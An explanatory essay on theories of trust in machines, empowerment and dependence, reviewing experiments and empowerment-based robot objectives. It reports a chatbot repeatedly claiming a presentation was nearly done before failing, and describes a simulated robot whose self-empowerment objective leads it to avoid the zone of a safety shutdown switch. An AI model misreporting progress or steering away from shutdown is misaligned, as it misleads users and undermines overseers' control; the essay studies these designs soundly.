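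An experiment by Zahedi and colleagues shows that people's trust does not simply follow the precision of their beliefs. They described a robot and its task to 123 people recruited online, who completed a trust questionnaire, watched a video of the robot, and then answered similar questions again. In one scenario, the robot had to lift a heavy block, and the 42 participants knew that it was equally likely to be a robot that could lift the block or one that could not. Half of them saw it succeed and half saw it fail. Both videos removed the uncertainty about which robot it was, so both should have made beliefs more precise, but trust rose after the success and fell after the failure. Scores for the robot's performance rose by 1.26 standard deviations among those who saw it succeed and fell by 1.83 among those who saw it fail.

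Two other scenarios tested the robot's methods and its goals. In one, the robot took a needlessly roundabout way to fetch a block, yet overall trust rose, perhaps because it succeeded. In the other, the robot could help either the participant's friend or the friend's rival to win a competition. The 18 people who saw it help the rival trusted it slightly less afterwards, but the fall was not statistically significant. Benevolence made little difference here, although Schoeller and colleagues place it at the top of the hierarchy. However, the groups were small, and participants did not have to work with the robot or bear any consequences of its choices beyond an imaginary recommendation to buy it.

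### Trust as reliable reduction of error

Schoeller and colleagues' text contains a reply to the dead arm example. They also describe trust as the best explanation for a "reliable" exchange with a machine, where "reliable" means a reliable way to reduce expected free energy. In active inference, a plan has low expected free energy if the agent expects it to bring about preferred outcomes or to teach the agent something. Once the operator knows that an arm is dead, she can expect neither from using it. An arm that she knows will smash the cups would not earn her trust either, however precisely she can predict the damage.

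The reply works, but it changes the theory. Trust now depends on what the person wants and on how well she could manage without the machine. Neither precision nor empowerment includes these factors, and empowerment counts the option of smashing the cups as equal to any other. For example, a person with a simple pacemaker that keeps a fixed rhythm sends it no commands, so she has no empowerment through it. But she may trust it completely because it keeps her heart beating as she needs. Her trust is hard to describe as a sense of control over an extended agent.

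According to the theory, people are drawn to a device that reduces errors faster than they expected. But Schoeller and colleagues also say that people come to expect the faster rate, so a machine that keeps working perfectly will stop exceeding expectations. Its appeal should then fade just as trust in it develops into faith. The theory must therefore separate people's attraction to a machine from their confidence in it to avoid a contradiction.

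People also keep using machines they do not consider reliable. Between April and June 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Participants most commonly reported that the chatbots had made them more able to shape their lives. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting, after repeated messages saying the work was nearly done. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. A medical student got investment advice that contained an invented figure, but this did not make him more cautious: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

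If trust is precision, the student distrusts the chatbot and should have gone back to other methods. The business owner fits the idea of error reduction better, since she weighed one failure against a large overall gain. But she described an average gain over many uses, and the theory requires a reliable reduction in error. Sheridan's list separates usefulness from reliability, and usefulness seems to have guided both people.

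The interviews cannot show how often errors drive people away, because Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who were still using chatbots daily. The researchers also stress that the agency their participants described was a broad feeling of capability, not the moment-to-moment sense of control that Schoeller and colleagues start from. A person may feel capable in this broad sense without any gain in true empowerment.

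### Not knowing the machine and depending on it

Schoeller and colleagues use "vulnerability" in two senses. The first, which they call "epistemic vulnerability", comes from not knowing how a machine works. The user has to infer its hidden workings from its behaviour and may become suspicious of its goals. (They attribute the suspicion to a "lack of opacity" in the published text, but they clearly mean "opacity", which is the wording in the preprint.) The second is dependence, as when people no longer remember phone numbers and would be stuck without the phone that stores them.

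The two can move in opposite directions as experience grows. Suppose the arm moves ten cups an hour. At first the operator can move eight by hand, but she gets slower as she stops practising. Her chance of a fault follows Laplace's formula, as before.

| Faultless days so far | Chance of a fault tomorrow | Cups per hour by hand | Cups lost per hour if the arm fails | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
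| 0 | 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 7 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 2 | 8 | 0.08 |

The chance of a fault falls to a fiftieth of its starting value, while the loss from a fault becomes four times as large. Schoeller and colleagues describe the same pattern for a consistently reliable system, where dependence, which they equate with risk, grows as uncertainty shrinks. In this example the expected loss also falls. The operator can use the expected loss to plan tomorrow's work, but to decide whether to keep practising by hand, she also needs to know the loss from a fault.

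An operator's uncertainty about a robotic arm can rise or fall together with her dependence on the arm or its manufacturer. If the manufacturer changed the arm's software every week, she could become less certain of its behaviour while losing her manual skill. If she learnt to repair the arm, she would understand it better and depend less on the manufacturer.

She also learns much more from practice about what the arm does than about how it works. Suppose that one arm holds its load in a power cut and another drops it. Until the power fails, both behave the same, and months of faultless work would give her equally precise beliefs about either. We should expect this kind of ignorance to last under active inference, which scores a model by its accuracy minus its complexity, so that the best model of a machine is simpler than the machine. Schoeller and colleagues point out that few smartphone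 users understand the operating system. People can therefore trust a machine in the theory's sense and still be epistemically vulnerable to whatever it has not yet done.

They also suggest that the wish to reduce such ignorance explains why curious operators have accidents with industrial robots. This is plausible, since someone who reaches into an arm's workspace to learn how it works could lose a finger. But the danger comes from being near the arm, and would be the same if she reached in for any other reason.

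### Whether empowerment measures dependence

Schoeller and colleagues connect vulnerability with empowerment in one sentence, where they write that vulnerability is a function of empowerment in the extended agent and add in brackets "the more extended the agent, the more vulnerable". They present this as something they have already shown, but their earlier discussion of empowerment does not mention vulnerability. They also do not say what the function is.

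The extended agent's empowerment is not enough to determine how much the person depends on the machine. Suppose two operators have identical robotic arms that can each put a cup in any of eight places. One operator sits beside the table and could put the cup in the same eight places by hand. The other is in a different city. Each has 3 bits of empowerment with the arm, but if the arm fails, the first still has 3 bits and the second has none.

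A better candidate, which the paper does not contain, is the difference between a person's empowerment with the machine and her empowerment just after it fails:

$$\Delta=\mathfrak{E}_{\text{with}}-\mathfrak{E}_{\text{after failure}}$$

This gives 0 bits for the operator beside the table and 3 bits for the one in the other city. It also works for the pacemaker. The wearer has no empowerment through the device, but if she needed it to stay conscious and it stopped, she would lose nearly all her empowerment over everything else. The second term has to be calculated from the state the person is in after the failure, because a worker on a raised platform whose motor has died may have fewer options than if she had never gone up.

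Even this difference measures only how many options she would lose. The loss is 3 bits whether the eight places hold cups or a patient's medicines, and the measure does not account for the chance that the machine will fail.

The claim in brackets also fails when a person adds a spare. Suppose that each arm breaks down independently on one day in ten. An operator with one arm is stuck on 10 per cent of days. If she has two and can do her job with either, she is stuck on only 1 per cent of days, but if the job needs both at once, she is stuck on 19 per cent. Extending herself with a second arm therefore makes her more exposed to breakdowns only if she needs both.

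### Networks of dependence

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) calls these two arrangements OR-dependence, when any one of several partners would do, and AND-dependence, when a person needs all of them. Its account of trust starts from dependence instead of control and is intended for both people and artificial agents.

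In their definition, one agent depends on another for a task if, in a given context and at a given time, it lacks the power to do the task and the other has that power. An agent has the power if it has the skills and resources that make success likely. This is objective dependence, which holds whether or not anyone is aware of it. Subjective dependence is the dependence an agent believes it has. The operator who thinks she can still work by hand, but has lost the skill, depends on the arm without knowing it. If she believes that only the arm can lift a heavy crate because she has forgotten the hoist in the cupboard, she believes in a dependence that doesn't exist.

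Falcone and Castelfranchi show that believing you depend on another agent involves half of trust, the belief that the agent is competent to do what you need. The other half is the belief that it is willing and will actually do it. An operator may know that only her rented arm can do the job and also suspect that its owner will switch it off next month. She knows that she depends on the arm, but she does not trust the arrangement. The theory of extended control cannot describe her as simply, because it treats trust as a requirement for extension and vulnerability as a result of extension.

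Their notion of power is still close to empowerment calculated from beliefs. They hold that agents do not really have a power unless they know they have it, so someone who learns of an ability becomes more powerful without gaining any new skill or resource. This agrees with the last column of the table of buttons, where labels raise the figure from 0 to 3 bits.

Dependence can also change what people do without changing how much they trust. The rule for reliance by Zahedi and colleagues makes this easy to see. A person accepts the machine's help if

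$$P(C)\,U_{+}+\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,U_{-}>-K$$

where U₊ is the value of success, U₋ the value of failure and K the cost of declining. Suppose that success is worth 10, failure is worth −90 and declining costs 5 because the operator can do the job by hand. She accepts only if she thinks the chance of success is above 85 per cent. If she loses her manual skill and declining comes to cost 40, she accepts at anything above 50 per cent. An operator who always put the chance at 70 per cent would thus begin to use the arm without trusting it any more than before. An analyst who inferred trust from use would take her growing dependence for growing trust.

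The accounts also differ on how dependence arises. For Schoeller and colleagues, it follows from better tools. People get used to faster progress, and the old methods lose their appeal, as when horses replaced walking and cars replaced horses. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe how one agent can deliberately make another dependent by taking away a skill or resource, creating a new goal that the other cannot reach alone, or persuading the other that the first agent's competitors are less able or less willing. The arm's manufacturer, for example, might take away a resource by buying back the operator's hand tools. Some of these methods work even if the beliefs they create are false.

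Dependence can be mutual, as when the operator needs the manufacturer for repairs and the manufacturer needs her fees. Falcone and Castelfranchi calculate an agent's potential for negotiation by adding up the partners with whom it has mutual dependence. Each partner counts for less if others compete for its help. A manufacturer with three other customers who want its technician at the same time counts a quarter as much as one that has only the operator to serve.

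Like the other account, this one does not measure vulnerability. It treats each dependence as either present or absent and leaves degrees of dependence to later work, which would take into account the value of the goal and the number of reliable alternatives. It also counts people as dependent if their own means are merely less convenient. By that standard, the operator who sits beside the table depends on the arm she operates even if she could stand up but would prefer not to. The paper is entirely theoretical, although Falcone and Castelfranchi plan to build a simulation.

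### Power over the people who trust

*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* uses active inference to look at reliance from the side of the party that others rely on. For any one agent, other agents are part of the outside world. The paper concludes that an agent maximises its empowerment among others partly by making them more predictable and more useful to itself. The easiest way to do this is often to bring their models of the world into line with its own.

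A central idea in Schoeller and colleagues' *Trust as Extended Control* is that a shared model is a basis for trust, because two agents with the same model can predict each other. But they may share a model because one of them had the power to impose it on the other, and the resulting trust would be just as precise.

The 2025 account suggests comparing how far each agent's beliefs have moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the final beliefs from the initial ones. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a shelf will hold a load, while the arm's planning program gives it 10 per cent. After discussion, both arrive at 20 per cent. Her beliefs have moved by 1.97 bits and the program's by only 0.06. According to the account, the agent whose beliefs move less may have more social power. But the divergences would be the same if the program just had better information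 about the shelf, so an analyst has to know what evidence each side had in order to interpret them.

Power can also act on precision directly. A leader who acts with great confidence may draw others towards its view, and may choose less efficient movements that make its intentions easier to read. A robot arm could do this harmlessly by swinging wide to show which cup it is about to take. The paper's formula for this influence has the opposite effect from the one the text describes. It selects the policy π that minimises

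$$G(\pi)+\alpha\cdot\text{precision}$$

where G is expected free energy and α is the power to affect how reliable beliefs seem. With a positive α, a policy scores better if it makes beliefs less precise. The term needs a minus sign, or a negative α, to express the intended idea.

The two applications of active inference also differ on vulnerability. Schoeller and colleagues expect a more extended agent to be more vulnerable. According to the account of social power, people who can draw on others' abilities are better protected, because they have more resources for absorbing errors and can reduce their own uncertainty while increasing other people's. On the same account, people under pressure trust whoever seems to promise them less uncertainty. The interviews by Beacock and colleagues fit this last point, since participants with unpredictable lives tended to use chatbots for more sensitive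 matters and reported the largest gains in agency. The interviews do not show that anyone exploited these participants.

The disagreement largely disappears once we ask how easily each side could replace the other. A firm that rents mechanical arms to a thousand operators extends itself through all of them, and loses about a thousandth of its rent when one leaves. But if the firm takes back the arm of an operator who has forgotten how to work by hand, she loses all her work.

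## Putting numbers on reliance and checking them against people

### A robot arm in bits

This example is invented and is not part of Schoeller and colleagues' theory. An operator puts cups on a table. She can reach two places by hand, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment over one move. She can reach eight places with a perfect robot arm, including those two, which gives her 3 bits. She sees where every cup ends up and uses the same method for a whole shift.

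Now suppose that the arm obeys nine commands in ten and otherwise puts the cup in one of the eight places at random. It sometimes hits the right place by luck, so a command succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1/8, or 0.9125, and each of the seven wrong places has a probability of 0.0125. Since the arm treats all commands alike, she attains the capacity by using them equally often. It is the 3 bits of a perfect arm minus the uncertainty that remains after a command:

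$$C=3-\left[0.9125\log_2\frac{1}{0.9125}+7\times0.0125\log_2\frac{1}{0.0125}\right]\approx 3-0.67=2.33$$

The table gives the differences that matter for reliance, in bits.

| | Perfect arm | Arm that obeys nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over working by hand | 2 | 1.33 |
| Loss if the arm fails and she can still work by hand | 2 | 1.33 |
| Loss if the arm fails and she can no longer work by hand | 3 | 2.33 |

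The first two rows are equal because a failure only returns her to where she started. Giving up the manual route adds 1 bit to the loss, although she still has 2.33 bits through the arm on an ordinary day. If she could choose between hand and arm for each cup, the manual route would have some value even while the arm works. She would use her hands for the two places they can reach, and her empowerment would rise to 2.52 bits.

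An operator who believes the arm is perfect puts her empowerment at 3 bits, which is 0.67 bits too high. She would probably find out soon, because the chance that her first eight commands all succeed is only 48 per cent. If the arm disobeyed one command in a thousand, she would wait more than 1,100 commands on average for the first misplaced cup, but her overestimate would be only 0.013 bits. Rare errors take the longest to discover and hardly change the empowerment figure, even if one of them breaks something valuable.

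Her empowerment also depends on the kind of mistake the arm makes. If it still disobeyed one command in ten, but stayed still and showed a warning light each time, she would have 2.70 bits. If it still misplaced cups, but she had time to repeat a command that went wrong, she would have at least 2.91 bits. An operator may therefore be right to trust an imperfect arm, because she can correct its mistakes.

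These figures capture part of the 2021 account, namely that the arm extends what the operator can do, that losing it reduces her options more once her own skill has gone, and that she can believe she has more control than she has. The figures leave out the chance of a breakdown, the value of the cups, the goals the arm's software serves and any fault nobody has seen yet. Schoeller and colleagues are also concerned with how trust develops, but the figures describe a single day, so a nervous beginner and a veteran who no longer checks the arm could both have 2.33 bits.

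### Proposed tests of the trust account

Schoeller and colleagues leave open which precise beliefs correspond to trust, but they suggest a way to find out. Two partners, such as a person and a robot, work together under controlled conditions. The researcher writes an active inference model of their exchange and adjusts its prior beliefs to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible under the model. This gives separate estimates of how confident the person is about the partner's responses, about what the observations mean and about which plans are worth considering. The researcher then checks which estimate correlates best with an established trust questionnaire. Researchers in computational psychiatry have considered the same approach for epistemic trust, which is a patient's confidence in a therapist, or perhaps a pupil's in a teacher, as a source of knowledge.

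In the arm example, the operator's plans could reveal her precision. A series of up to seven commands has a better than even chance of going exactly as intended. If one operator enters seven commands before looking up and another looks up after each one, they probably have different beliefs about the arm.

But an operator's choices depend on the stakes as well as on trust, and she may check constantly because the glasses she is moving are expensive. A researcher could separate the two by varying the stakes, or by asking her before each command where the cup will go and how sure she is. The researcher could also use her answers to calculate her believed empowerment and compare it with the true 2.33 bits.

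Wilson and colleagues apply "computational phenotyping", as psychiatrists call this use of models, to AI systems. They change the beliefs of a simulated agent in their maze and use empowerment to tell apart agents with no agency, some agency and a lot of it. They calculate empowerment from known beliefs, whereas the proposed test of trust has to infer beliefs from behaviour.

Schoeller and colleagues also propose measuring brain activity. The N1 is a dip in the brain's electrical response about a tenth of a second after a stimulus. The dip is smaller when people produce or predict the stimulus themselves than when it comes from outside. A researcher could play a tone whenever the gripper closes and see whether the operator's N1 shrinks as she learns to trust the arm.

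A smaller N1 would not by itself show that she feels in control, because prediction alone can reduce it. Tones at regular intervals might have the same effect even if she had no influence over them. A better experiment would compare tones that she triggers with tones that she can predict equally well but not affect. Without that comparison, we cannot use the N1 to distinguish trust as a sense of control from trust as predictability, and the example of the dead arm depended on that distinction.

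The third proposal uses boredom and surprise to detect people who rely on a machine too much or too little. Schoeller and colleagues treat boredom as a sign of overreliance, which leaves surprise for underreliance, although their abstract lists the pair in the opposite order. There is a case for both readings. In information theory, the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. When a cup lands in a particular wrong place, an operator who knows the arm's true error rate has 6.3 bits of surprise, while one who believes the arm disobeys only once in a thousand commands has 13 bits. Surprise at a mistake therefore suggests overreliance. But an operator who thinks the arm disobeys half the time has 0.83 bits of surprise at every success, compared with 0.13 bits for the well-informed operator, so surprise at a success suggests underreliance. Surprise is informative only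 if the researcher records what caused it.

### Capacity in a steering task

The experiments in the rest of this section provide evidence about whether people notice how much empowerment they have and whether they seek more of it, but they did not measure trust.

In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) calculated capacity for an interface and then asked people to use it. Twelve participants steered a car along a randomly moving road on a mobile phone. At each step, they could move the car five pixels left, move it five pixels right or leave it where it was. Each participant drove for two minutes in each of three conditions. The table gives the empowerment over one step, converted to bits, and the number of people who liked each condition most and least.

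| Condition | Delay | Noise (standard deviation) | Empowerment | Liked most | Liked least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | None | 1.58 | 9 | 1 |
| Medium | None | 5 pixels | 0.49 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 10 steps, about 0.3 seconds | 5 pixels | 0.06 | 0 | 7 |

The delay lowers empowerment in this model only because of the noise. The phone has every command the participant has given, so without noise it could calculate the car's present position from an old observation. With noise, errors from ten unseen steps accumulate, and the next step adds another. The total variance is 11 × 5², or 275, while a command moves the car by only five pixels. The formula for a Gaussian channel gives ½ log₂(1 + 25/275), or 0.063 bits, which is very close to the figure Trendafilov and Murray-Smith obtained by simulation.

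People made fewer errors and spent less time off the road in the high condition than in either of the others. Average time off the road, frustration, perceived performance and perceived uncertainty all followed the order of the empowerment figures. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith suggest that designers could use empowerment calculations to decide which versions of a system are worth testing on people.

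That is a sensible use, but the experiment is weak evidence that people respond to empowerment in particular. Noise and delay make steering harder by almost any measure, and any quantity that fell across the three conditions would have fit the results equally well. A stronger test would compare two interfaces with the same empowerment but different mixtures of noise and delay.

The ratings also did not follow the size of the changes. Participants rated their uncertainty about the car's position on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were significantly higher in the low condition than in the other two, although only 0.42 bits were lost from medium to low, compared with 1.10 from high to medium. This may be partly because the display showed the car as a point hidden in a cloud of points, and the cloud was wider in the low condition, so participants could see the extra uncertainty.

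Empowerment could not predict differences between individuals, because the calculated figure was the same for everyone in a condition. As the disturbances grew, four people reduced their finger movements and steering by nearly 20 per cent, three increased them by 20 per cent or more, and five kept them roughly constant. The study measured capacity, behaviour and some feelings about control. *An information-theoretic account of human–computer interaction* (Trendafilov, 2017) discusses the study again, alongside two experiments in which people worked together to reach a target, and stresses how much effort it takes to obtain a model accurate enough for these measures.

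### Information in what operators do

Other researchers apply information theory to how people operate controls, without calculating capacity. Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2021) asked people to balance inverted pendulums of different lengths, a task like keeping a broom upright on your palm. If skill came from routine, experts' actions should vary less. If experts control what they perceive, the pendulum's states should vary less, but their actions need not. The results favoured the second view, since skilled control went with low entropy in the pendulum's states and high entropy in people's actions.

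A skilled operator's log may contain many different small corrections that all keep the arm steady. The outcomes then vary little because she is good at the job.

In *Information Rate of Human Manual Control of Unstable Systems*, Lupu, Sun and Mao measured the entropy rate of an operator's commands, which is the new information they contain per unit of time, under different delays and degrees of instability. This measure also describes behaviour, since commands can vary a great deal without having any effect.

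Trendafilov and Polani (2019), in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law*, use empowerment in a simulated arm. Fitts' law relates the time a person needs to reach a target to its distance and width. They suggest that empowerment may partly determine how people plan the path of such movements. To support this, data from people's own movements would have to show that people prefer paths with high empowerment to paths that are merely quick or easy.

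### Exploration in games

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyses data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720. The game gives no score. Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce in combination with others. "Human" can produce 83 and "alien" only one, so making a human out of life and clay is more empowering than making an alien out of life and space.

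This is a count of possible outcomes, not a channel capacity. Its logarithm would roughly equal the one-step capacity of a player who already had every other element, but hardly any players did. The study compared measured behaviour with these counts.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it could produce many others. They were also more likely to keep playing after recently making empowering elements, though recent successes in themselves made them slightly more likely to stop. To test explanations of players' choices, Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. They used neural networks trained on the meanings of words and on parts of the game to estimate what players expected. Empowerment predicted choices better (coefficient 0.38) than a preference for seldom-used elements did (0.22).

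A failed combination produces nothing and so has no empowerment, which means that players who seemed to seek empowerment might only have wanted their combinations to work. Brändle and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with pairs that either both succeeded or both failed. Empowerment still predicted choices, but the coefficient was only 0.08. Players' tendency to reuse recent elements was much stronger than either motive, partly because unsuccessful elements stay in the playing area.

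They then ran two smaller games with the same hidden rules, one with meaningful names and pictures (97 people) and one with nonsense names and scrambled pictures (98 people). Empowerment predicted choices in the meaningful game (coefficient 0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). Brändle and colleagues conclude that people use what they know about the world to guess which elements will open up further possibilities. If so, players were responding to their own estimate of empowerment. However, scrambling also removed whatever made "human" more interesting in itself than "alien", so the experiment does not fully separate wanting more options from being interested in the subject.

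Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, came closer to the formal definition. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to twelve play Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal. From each player's record, they estimated how often each action in each state led to each next state. They calculated the capacity of every state with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and added up the results. Players with higher totals unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

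This correlation is hard to interpret because each additional state can only raise the sum. A player who has explored more will tend to score higher, whether or not any single state offers more control. Lidayan and colleagues also assume that untried actions lead to every state with equal probability, which they equate with low empowerment. That is right if the player has tried nothing in a state, because all actions then look the same. But if there are 100 possible next states and the player has tried one action once, its result looks certain and is therefore easy to tell apart from the results of the untried actions. The capacity jumps to 0.96 bits. A player who tried one action in each of twenty states would score about 19 bits without trying any action twice in the same state.

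Progress also correlated with measures other than empowerment. In adults, these were the variety of states visited and the information gained from unfamiliar actions. In children, progress correlated with variety but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that the values depend on how they simplified the game's states. The study estimated capacity from experience and related it to behaviour. It did not vary the players' empowerment, so it cannot show that they explored in order to gain more of it.

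### Choosing between controllable and random machines

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) varied how much control people had over a machine's output. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines, each of which had a small, a medium and a large slot and turned a medium-sized star into another star. One machine produced the same size from every slot, large for some participants and medium for the rest. Another produced a star that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. Participants then said which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which they would keep to play with.

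Yiu and colleagues measured choices and did not calculate capacity, but capacity is easy to work out for three slots. For participants who saw the first machine make large stars, the table also gives the capacity if leaving the star alone counts as a fourth action.

| Machine | Empowerment, three slots | With the option of leaving the star alone | Children who chose it for work | Adults who chose it for work |
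|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size from every slot | 0 | 1 | 31% | 18% |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 | 1.58 | 49% | 75% |
| Random size | 0 | 0.47 | 20% | 7% |

(Yiu and colleagues print 66.7 per cent for adults who chose the random machine, but their test statistic fits 6.67.)

Most adults and nearly half the children chose the machine with the highest empowerment. If choosing a slot is the only action counted, the other two machines both have zero empowerment, yet more people chose the predictable one. They may value predictability for its own sake, or they may count leaving the star alone as an option, in which case the empowerment figures rank the machines in the same order as the choices. Some participants saw the predictable machine make medium stars, which left the star unchanged, so for them its empowerment would be zero on either calculation. Comparing their choices with those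 of the other participants would therefore help to decide between the explanations.

When asked about play, 59 per cent of adults still chose the machine whose stars matched the slots, but only 31 per cent of children did, and their choices were spread evenly across the machines. Both groups became more interested in the random machine. Children's preference for the matching machine was weaker when nobody asked them to make anything, which is some evidence against the idea that a desire for empowerment drives their play. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially drawn to information, although the children's answers may just be noisier.

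In a second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults tried two machines. One let them control the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Both machines give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, over the whole result, so that total can't be used to choose between them. To make things bigger, 73 per cent of the children and 80 per cent of the adults chose the first machine. To make things brighter, 71 per cent of the children and 88 per cent of the adults chose the second. Most people therefore noticed which feature each machine let them control, and chose according to the goal.

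Yiu and colleagues conclude more broadly that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily increases its empowerment. This is true of the operator who learns which of her unlabelled buttons opens the gripper, but not of the operator who thinks her arm is perfect. When she discovers that it fails to follow one command in ten, her model improves, but her believed empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.33 and what the arm can do stays the same.

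### Evidence about the feeling of control

People's choices show what they prefer, but not how much control they feel. Studies of infants give some hints about that feeling. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which babies as young as three months learnt to move a mobile tied to one foot with a ribbon. In similar experiments, babies turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on lights. They kept doing so even when they barely glanced at the result. They also smiled and cooed when their movements reliably caused the effect, but not when it happened independently of them. That suggests they enjoyed the control as well as the display, though a smile is only indirect evidence of what a baby feels.

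Melnikoff and colleagues found in 2022 that empowerment in adults was associated with flow, which Lidayan and colleagues describe as a feeling of spontaneous, unproblematic mastery. Schoeller and colleagues derive trust from the sense of agency, and flow is closer to that sense than a choice of machine is. But someone can be absorbed in a task and still misjudge the equipment, and a link between flow and empowerment does not show that an operator could feel the difference between 3 bits and 2.33 bits.

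## Machines built to keep people empowered

Suppose a crate on the operator's table leaves room for cups in only two places, and an assistant built into the robot arm has time for one job before she takes over. It could fetch a cup, but it does not know which cup she wants. It could instead push the crate aside, which would let her put a cup in any of eight places and raise her empowerment from 1 bit to 3. A designer can get this behaviour by making her empowerment the assistant's objective. In each state s, the assistant then takes the action

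$$a_R^*=\arg\max_{a_R}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathfrak{E}_H(s')\mid s,a_R\right]$$

where s′ is the state that follows and $\mathfrak{E}_H$ is the person's empowerment there. Jung and colleagues used the same rule for an agent's own empowerment. Here the machine chooses and the person gets the options.

### Empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed human empowerment as one of three guides for robots that share space with people. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had given his robots three laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey people unless that would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. To follow these laws, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm", and lawyers still argue about what that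 word covers. Salge and Polani wanted guides that a robot could calculate from a model of how actions change sensor readings. With A for actions, S′ for later readings, and H and R for the human and the robot, they use three capacities:

$$\mathfrak{E}_R=\max_{p(a_R)} I(A_R;S_R'),\qquad \mathfrak{E}_H=\max_{p(a_H)} I(A_H;S_H'),\qquad \mathfrak{E}_{H\to R}=\max_{p(a_H)} I(A_H;S_R')$$

The robot's own empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_R$, replaces the law of self-protection, because a broken robot has none. Human empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_H$, replaces the law against harm, because an injured or trapped person can do less. Salge and Polani replace the law of obedience with human-to-robot transfer empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_{H\to R}$, the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. It is high when the human can change what the robot senses. Salge and Polani do not claim that the three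 capacities reproduce the laws or amount to a complete ethics for robots.

They illustrated the capacities with simulations of a human and a robot on a flat floor. The human's sensor registered only the human's position, and the robot's sensor only the robot's. They calculated one of the capacities for every place where the robot could stand and mapped the results. A robot driven by that capacity would move towards the high points on the map.

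In one simulation, a laser beam bars the human's way but does not affect the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the robot blocks it and the human can walk past. This holds only when the human is close enough to pass the beam within the horizon. Human empowerment is low when the robot stands right next to the human and gets in the way. When the robot is far from both the human and the beam, moving slightly does not change human empowerment, so the robot would have no reason to move.

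Another simulation has a safety switch that turns the robot off when it comes too close to the human. The robot's own empowerment drops to zero there, so a robot guided by it alone would keep its distance. Transfer empowerment has the opposite effect, because it rises slightly in a ring at the shutdown distance, where the human can step forward or back to decide whether the robot keeps running. This is exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall. Salge and Polani point out that if one party fully controls the robot's position, the other has no control over it.

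In the last simulation, the robot copies the human's movements whenever it can see the human, so transfer empowerment is high wherever there is a clear line of sight, even at a distance. The robot doesn't have to copy the human for this to work. If the human has five moves and the robot answers each with a distinct move, the human has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of transfer empowerment over one step, even if the robot always goes the opposite way. Salge and Polani hope people would learn such responses and use their movements as gestures to direct the robot.

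These maps show where a robot would go, but no physical robot was run. The paper's example of a physical robot comes from a 2013 project by Leu and colleagues, whose robot followed a person around a room while keeping its own empowerment high. It stayed away from walls and avoided a narrow passage. The engineers had programmed the person-following behaviour separately.

The choice of sensors determines what such a robot protects. If the human and the robot could both sense everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be equal. A robot that models a person as sensing only their own position will protect their freedom of movement, but it could switch off all the lights without lowering its estimate of the person's empowerment. The horizon matters as much, because over a few steps the objective favours actions such as stopping a bullet or preventing a fall. Salge and Polani concede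 that it would need a far longer horizon to favour measures that restrict people now and benefit them later, such as environmental laws.

The designer must also decide how to combine the three capacities. A strict ranking, like that of Asimov's laws, would not work because almost anything the robot does changes human empowerment slightly, so the lower-ranked capacities would never affect its choice. A weighted sum avoids this, but the designer must choose the weights. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough over a long enough horizon, because a robot that has broken down or wandered off can no longer help anyone. They did not test this, and empowerment is hardest to calculate over long horizons.

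### Companions in a dungeon game

*Intrinsically motivated general companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a non-player character, one controlled by the computer, that accompanies a player through a dungeon. This companion maximises a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and the transfer empowerment from companion to player. Salge and Polani later preferred transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from player to companion. In the examples they reproduce, the horizon is two moves, and each character senses what lies within a certain distance of it.

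In one of these examples, enemies threaten both the companion and the player at once. The companion first gets itself out of danger, then rescues the player and finally defends itself. The player, who has more health, takes minor damage in the meantime. Asimov's ranking would forbid this order, but a player may well prefer to lose a little health and keep the companion. In another example, the player walks down a narrow corridor. A companion driven only by its own empowerment stays behind because the corridor leaves it few moves. Adding transfer empowerment makes it follow, since from far away it cannot affect what the player senses.

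The companion also needed a model of the player. At first this model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the companion kept out of the line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues then added a "trust" assumption, that the player would never do anything that killed the companion, and the companion became less inclined to flee. Trust here is a belief about what another agent will choose to do, whereas Schoeller and colleagues use the word for confidence in the results of one's own actions.

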